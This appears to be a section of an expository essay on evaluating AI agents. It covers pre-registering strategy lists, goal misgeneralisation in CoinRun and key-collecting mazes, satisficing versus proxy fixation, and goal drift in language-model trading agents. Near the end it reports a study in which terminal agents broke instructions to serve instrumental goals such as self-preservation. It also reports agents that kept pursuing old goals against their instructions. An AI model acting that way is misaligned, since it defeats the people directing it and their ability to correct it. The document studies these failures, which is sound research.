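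Yang and colleagues changed their reference set after seeing outputs, refining a few strategy families when the models' solutions revealed distinctions or equivalences that the human solutions hadn't. This is reasonable when building a first classification. A family can look like a single strategy until a solution fits only half of its description, and forcing that solution into the old category would also produce a wrong count. Hou and Tang didn't have this difficulty because their lists were complete.

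The disadvantage is that the outputs helped define the categories used to score them. Splitting a family adds an entry that a model can miss, and merging two families removes one. The paper gives totals only for the final families, so readers can't tell how much the revisions changed the scores. The effect is probably small, since there were only a few changes among 217 families, but publishing the totals for the original families as well would have shown its size.

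### A protocol for freezing a list

An evaluator can combine the advantages of both procedures by fixing one list and allowing open changes to a second.

1. Recruit several people to write the list who haven't seen the agent's outputs and don't work on the agent. Each should work alone at first. Record who contributed each strategy and how long they spent.
2. State the purpose of the comparison and write the sameness rule, with examples. For the odd numbers, the rule has to settle whether proofs that use the same identity count as one strategy.
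3. Fix the prompt, the number of attempts and the treatment of failed replies. Hou and Tang, for example, repeated a request once if the reply reached the length limit. They then kept the second reply, even if the first would have scored better.
4. Deposit the list, the rule and the plan with a third party that records the date. If the list has to stay secret, deposit a cryptographic hash of the file instead. This is a short code that anyone can recompute once the file is public, and it would almost certainly differ if someone had altered the file.
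5. Run the agent and have coders label the outputs without knowing which agent produced them. Coders should judge validity separately from the match to a strategy, and be able to label a solution as unlisted or unclear.
6. Keep the frozen list unchanged, and put any amendments in a dated second version with a reason for each.

Coding can be only partly blind, because a coder may recognise an agent's style. Asking every agent to answer in the same short format helps, as does mixing in solutions written by people.

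The amendment rule should specify in advance which changes to the list are allowed. If coders find a valid unlisted strategy, they add it to the second version of the list. If a listed strategy turns out to be invalid, the evaluator marks the error and reports the score with and without that strategy. If the boundary between two strategies has to move, coders relabel every agent's outputs under the new boundary, including those that seemed unaffected.

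Registered reports have similar rules. According to *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution*, researchers whose plans go wrong might ask the journal to approve an amendment. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* explains that researchers must label any extra analyses as post hoc. Van den Akker and colleagues gave a good example in their own preregistered study. They had planned to include predictions of no effect, but later realised that this made the comparison unfair. They left these predictions out, explained why and reported the result both ways, with little difference between the two.

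### Three of five and five of seven

Suppose the agent that proved the odd-number formula with *b*, *c* and *d* also gave two valid proofs that weren't on the frozen list.

- In *f*, each odd number 2*k* − 1 is the area under the line *y* = 2*x* between *x* = *k* − 1 and *x* = *k*. Together these areas make a triangle with base *n* and height 2*n*, so the total is *n*².
- In *g*, the running total grows by an amount that itself rises by 2 each time, so it must be a quadratic formula in *n*. The first three totals, 1, 4 and 9, show that the formula is *n*².

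The evaluator should report that the agent used three of five strategies on the frozen list (60%) and five of seven on the amended list (71%). It missed *a* and *e* on both lists. Nobody could have adjusted the first score to suit the outputs, but it leaves out *f* and *g*. The second score includes them, but it favours the agent because the agent supplied both.

This advantage is automatic. If an agent finds *r* of *m* listed strategies and *u* valid unlisted ones, adding the unlisted ones to the list changes its score from *r*/*m* to (*r* + *u*)/(*m* + *u*). Each addition raises the score unless the agent had already found everything on the list.

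Now suppose a second agent uses *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*, and nothing outside the list.

| Agent | Strategies used | Frozen list | Amended list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *b*, *c*, *d*, *f*, *g* | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Second | *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The second agent leads on the frozen list and trails on the amended one, although its answers are the same. It didn't produce *f* or *g*, which are real strategies, but they are on the amended list only because the first agent produced them. The first agent therefore could not have missed them. If the report gives only the amended scores, readers may think that both agents were judged against a list of seven strategies drawn up in advance.

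The evaluator can avoid this by marking *f* and *g* as the first agent's discoveries and reporting "three listed and two unlisted" for one agent and "four listed and none unlisted" for the other. For a fairer comparison, the evaluator can freeze the list of seven as a new version and give both agents fresh attempts. The first agent then has to find *f* and *g* again, and may well miss them if it first found them by luck.

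### Incomplete lists and leaked lists

A list fixed in advance can still omit good strategies. For example, neither version of the list includes the proof that doubles the sum of 1 to *n*. An evaluator who remembers this proof only after reading the outputs must wait until the next version to add it, even if the reason for adding it has nothing to do with the agent. People who learned from the same textbooks may also omit the same proofs, even when working independently.

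Dating the list also doesn't prevent tailoring that happened before the date. Someone who knows that an agent always uses induction could fill the list with proofs that don't use induction and freeze it the same day. Hou and Tang deliberately used earlier answers to form their predictions, which is sensible when testing whether a prediction holds. But using an agent's earlier answers to choose which strategies to blame it for missing would bias the score, so the people who write the list shouldn't know the agent's habits.

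A model trained after the list is published may learn the strategies from it, so using one of them is weaker evidence that the model can find strategies for itself. The same is true of competition solutions that are already online.

Hou and Tang looked for one sign of such learning. Each of their ZebraLogic puzzles came from a public puzzle with a single solution, and a model that had memorised that solution might favour it over the new puzzle's other solutions. When they shuffled the presentation, the three main models gave the original solution within 0.6 percentage points of the expected rate, though the uncertainty was about five points either way. They still couldn't tell whether the models had seen the puzzles in training.

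Depositing only the hash keeps the strategies secret until the test is over. Other researchers then need the full list to check the coding, so the evaluator must publish it or share it privately. If the list becomes public, the evaluator needs new tasks and a new frozen list to fairly test models trained afterwards.

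## CoinRun: satisficing, limited search or proxy fixation

A list of strategies fixed in advance can show that an agent missed one, but not why. The agent may have settled for a strategy that was good enough, lacked the time or knowledge to find another, or pursued a stand-in for the goal. The best-known experiments on this last case use CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained agents with the coin always in the same place, then moved it.

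### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original CoinRun game, in which the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Collecting the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. A level also ends when the character hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 time steps.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

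Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward. The reward was correct, but during training, running to the end and fetching the coin earned the same amount.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, with some jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible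 behind it.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward but doesn't choose actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

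### Collecting useless keys

Another of their experiments used mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing by itself. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen while chests remained closed.

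Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. When jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented the results online in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the commenter adamShimi suggested that the agent might instead be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. Such an agent would still be pursuing the chests, but in a wasteful order.

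The detours may have lost the agent little reward. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.1%. A detour of 100 steps before the last chest would lower that chest's value by 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. An agent that chases a picture of a key until the episode ends loses the whole reward for any chest it could have opened, so those episodes are better evidence of a wrong goal than the detours.

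*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker tendency to pursue useless keys in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

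Another grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. This may reveal a preference, but the model didn't miss a better alternative, because neither path was shorter.

### What retained skill shows

An agent that lacked the skill to handle new CoinRun levels would die or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues' agents crossed those levels competently, so the researchers took the failure to collect the coin as evidence of a wrong goal.

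They also give a formal version of this reasoning. It compares two explanations of an agent's path *τ*. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*. In the other, it follows a fixed rule *d* that links observations to actions without pursuing anything. If *η* is the weight given in advance to each reward function or rule, the probabilities of the path are

*p*_agt(*τ*) = Σ_*R* *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*) and *p*_dev(*τ*) = Σ_*d* *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*).

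By their definition, an agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and *p*_agt is greater than *p*_dev on average.

The researchers tried this on a small grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was pursuing a goal when the paths led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 6.7% when they imitated an agent wandering at random until it met a memorised route. But the researchers say the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the diagnosis depends on the agents' behavior and a few experiments such as the permeable wall.

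An agent's skill at running and jumping also doesn't show that it can fetch a coin from a new place. In training, the coin was never behind the character or halfway through a level, so the agent may not have learned to recognise it there or turn back for it. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognise a coin that has moved.

jbkjr and Langosco looked for signs of this inside a network trained on CoinRun. In ordinary levels, one feature of the network seemed to detect coins. When the coins moved, several features responded to them, often together with other objects. They considered this inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who had helped develop the method they used, pointed out that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which could also have affected the features. He still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end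 of the level.

Armstrong and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the standard agent could have fetched the coin. Their program examined test levels without receiving any reward and proposed two possible goals, the end of the level and the coin. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on that goal and then collected 71.7% of the coins. It also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had got stuck. The extra training was short compared with the standard agent's 200 million steps, but because of it, the result doesn't prove that the original agent could have done the same. The method is proprietary, and the paper comes partly from the company that developed it.

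### Putting the coin in other places during training

Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. adamShimi read the published graph as showing a threefold drop, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of these levels rose.

It is surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent that ignored the coin would still have lost very little reward. Armstrong and colleagues' simple program ran right and got a moved coin by accident about 55.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that always ran right would lose roughly 2% × 44.5%, or 0.9%, of its possible training reward.

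*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that a modest change in training prevented it. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks required more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Agents relied on location unless the cheese's position varied over quite a large region in the training mazes.

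*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can come close to the highest average reward and still misgeneralise, because failures in rare levels barely affect the average. This can't happen if the agent minimises its worst expected *regret*, the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. In grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find a policy that minimised it.

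### Good enough, too costly or unknown

In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often choose without comparing every option. They set an *aspiration level*, the least they will accept, and take the first option that reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on a minimum price and accept the first offer that meets it. The seller may raise the minimum if good offers are plentiful and lower it if they are scarce.

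Stopping because more search isn't worth the effort is a different rule, though it may look the same to an observer. Suppose each further step has a 0.1 chance of finding an improvement worth 4. The expected gain is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so another step is worth taking if the effort counts as a loss of 0.2 but not if it counts as a loss of 0.5. At the higher figure, searching until the improvement turned up would take ten steps on average and lose 5 to gain 4.

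A satisficer compares the option with an aspiration level instead of making this calculation. If the option is worth 6 and the aspiration level is 5, the satisficer stops, even if another step would subtract only 0.2 from the payoff. If the aspiration level is 8, the satisficer continues, even if the step would subtract 0.5.

Doubling all the payoffs, but not the cost of searching, also separates the two rules. The expected gain from a step rises to 0.8, which is more than the step's cost of 0.5, so someone who had stopped because of that cost should start searching again. The satisficer's option is now worth 12, further above the aspiration level of 5, so the satisficer has no reason to continue unless that level rises too.

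If the problem is limited search, a larger search budget may help an agent that ran out of time, although GPT-5.6 Sol found few Python solutions even in 512 answers. A larger budget can't provide a fact that the agent lacks.

To look for gaps in GPT-OSS-20B's knowledge, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. They then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the right goal with a faulty map.

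This figure is only a rough guide because the reconstruction identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its errors can make a bad move look reasonable by chance. These grids also had no keys, so the result doesn't explain the model's detours to useless keys.

To say that an agent is fixated on a proxy is to make a claim about what it pursues. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives test scores as an example of a proxy for education. A teacher who raises test scores isn't necessarily fixated on them, since better teaching may raise them too. A fixated teacher would keep drilling pupils for the test even when they could use a method that taught the pupils more.

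### Five ways to change the task

An evaluator can separate these explanations by changing the task and seeing how the agent responds.

| Change | Satisficing | Search costs too much | Limited search or missing knowledge | Proxy fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes | No extra search unless the aspiration level rises | Longer search | No improvement if the agent is already at its limit | More effort on the proxy |
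| Enlarge the search budget | Little change | More search if each step becomes cheaper | Improvement if time was short, but not if a fact was missing | Little change, or better results on the proxy |
| Point out the alternative | May keep the first option, which is still good enough | Switches, because finding the alternative is now free | Switches if able to carry it out | Keeps pursuing the proxy |
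| Remove the familiar route | Looks for another acceptable option | Searches again | Fails if it can't find or carry out another option | Looks for another route to the proxy |
| Break the link between proxy and goal | Looks further once the old option is no longer good enough | Searches again if the likely gain is now larger | Continues if unaware of the break | Continues even when aware of the break |

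These explanations share some predictions. An agent that switches when someone points out the alternative may have been avoiding the effort of searching, or may not have known about the alternative. Hou and Tang's cues can't distinguish between the two. Removing the familiar route, as on the chess control board, shows what a solver can find but not why it stopped earlier. Breaking the link between the proxy and the goal is the most direct test of fixation, but only if the agent has enough information to notice the break.

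Several causes can also combine. A delivery agent might use distance as a stand-in for cost and accept the first route under 50 kilometres, which is satisficing on a proxy. In CoinRun, a lack of information probably helped create the proxy, since the agents never saw a training level where running right didn't lead to the coin.

Evaluators can build such changes into realistic tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents working in a computer terminal would break instructions in order to do something useful for other goals, such as self-preservation. Eight versions of the test varied factors including the stakes, the clarity of the instructions and whether honest routes were blocked. After adjustment, the agents showed this behavior in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

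### Applying the tests to CoinRun

Moving the coin broke the link between running right and earning a reward, but the agents kept running right. They hadn't settled for a good enough result, because reaching the end earned nothing once the coin was elsewhere. Limited search is also an unlikely explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' network chooses each action directly from the current image, without searching.

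Making the coin's reward ten times larger in the test levels would reveal little, because the agent's behavior depends on the rewards it received in training and wouldn't change. Nobody can point out the coin in words either, because the agent takes no instructions.

The remaining explanations are proxy fixation and an inability to recognise or fetch a coin in an unfamiliar place. To help separate them, an evaluator could leave the coin where it is and block the way to the end of the level. If the agent then went to the coin, that would show it was able to, and its earlier neglect would be better evidence of a competing goal. If it kept jumping against the barrier, both explanations would remain possible.

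The experiments so far strongly support the claim that moving right, not the coin, guided the agents' behavior. They give weaker support to the claim that the agents could have fetched the coin instead.

### Trading agents that keep an old goal

Language-model agents are easier to test, because an evaluator can change their instructions and history without retraining them. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues asked agents to manage a portfolio of shares. The final goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but the agents first had to pursue profit as a step towards it. Once the fund reached a certain size, they were supposed to sell their high-emission shares and return to minimising emissions.

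All four models date from 2024. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially from the goal after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, but in the hardest setting it failed to sell many of its old shares.

Arike and colleagues then deleted the record of the profit phase to remove the familiar route, but kept the portfolio and the instructions. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase, so a more complicated portfolio hadn't caused the increase. The result doesn't show whether the agents had adopted profit as a goal or were merely repeating earlier actions, because deleting the record would remove the basis for either.

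Another test replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless text. The more of this text the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. Copying a pattern can therefore cause failure even when the pattern serves no goal. Most of the correlations between this effect and the original drift weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues consider the result only suggestive.

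Newer models drift less, but not in every setting. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with profit as the final goal. Of the models they tested, only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably during 30 steps of pressure to favour low emissions. They then had other models take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the goal.

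The measure of drift can make an agent's goal look more mistaken than it is. If *G* is the amount invested in shares that fit the goal, *B* the amount in shares that don't and *T* the total budget, drift is

0.5 − 0.5 × (*G* − *B*) / *T*.

Suppose an agent inherits £80 of the wrong shares and invests £20 of new money in the right ones. Its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (20 − 80)/100 = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1, even though every new purchase was correct. Menon and colleagues saw this pattern in several models, which bought the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones. They count this as drift because the instructions explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget.

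They also tested whether clearer instructions helped. GPT-5-mini drifted somewhat after a takeover when the prompt didn't say that the budget included shares already held. When the prompt did say so, it followed the goal consistently, so missing information is the best explanation for its drift. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse, so unclear instructions explain much less of their drift.

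Extra reasoning, which is roughly equivalent to a larger search budget, sometimes helped. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the original instructions halfway through a run without announcing it. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal, while the reasoning version adopted the new one. The standard version may not have noticed the change, or it may have noticed and continued anyway. Adding the sentence "Your goal has changed" would help distinguish between these explanations.

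For most of these models, copying past behavior or missing information explains the evidence at least as well as proxy fixation does. Neither set of experiments varied the stakes. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, and most models' results varied considerably between runs.

### When the alternative doesn't count

A claim of fixation depends on having the right goal and the right list of alternatives. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted lines, but correct behaviour if the designer wanted yellow objects. The training reward fits both goals, so it can't be used to determine which verdict is correct.

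The verdict also depends on what the evaluator compares the result with. In an example from Neth, the true goal is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy is happiness alone. With limited resources, the best possible total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Maximising happiness gives a total of about 4.25 and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. Someone who looks only at the change from the start might call the proxy a success in the second case, although a much better option was available.

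An option outside the agent's *action set*, the actions it can take, can't support a claim of fixation. If the CoinRun character could only move right, a coin behind it would no longer be an alternative. An option the agent couldn't have known about doesn't support the claim either. Suppose a level hid the coin until the character had passed the only turning that led to it. A judge with a map of the level would see a missed coin, but the agent had no reason to take the turning. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their agent the whole grid.

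To judge the delivery agent that chose the shortest road over a cheaper, toll-free route, an evaluator would first have to confirm that the stated goal was to minimize cost, that the cheaper route was on the agent's map and that the agent knew the tolls. Closing the short road would show whether the agent could find and use the other route. The evaluator could then reopen the short road, double its tolls and tell the agent what both routes cost. If the agent still chose the short road, its choice would be hard to explain by limited search or missing knowledge.

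The evaluator would still have to rule out satisficing, since the agent's budget might cover even the higher price. They could test this by setting a budget that only the toll-free route could meet. To check that distance was the proxy, they could then vary distance and travel time separately, much as the permeable wall separated moving right from reaching the wall. If the agent kept choosing the shortest road even when it was slower and over budget, that would be good evidence that it was fixated on distance.
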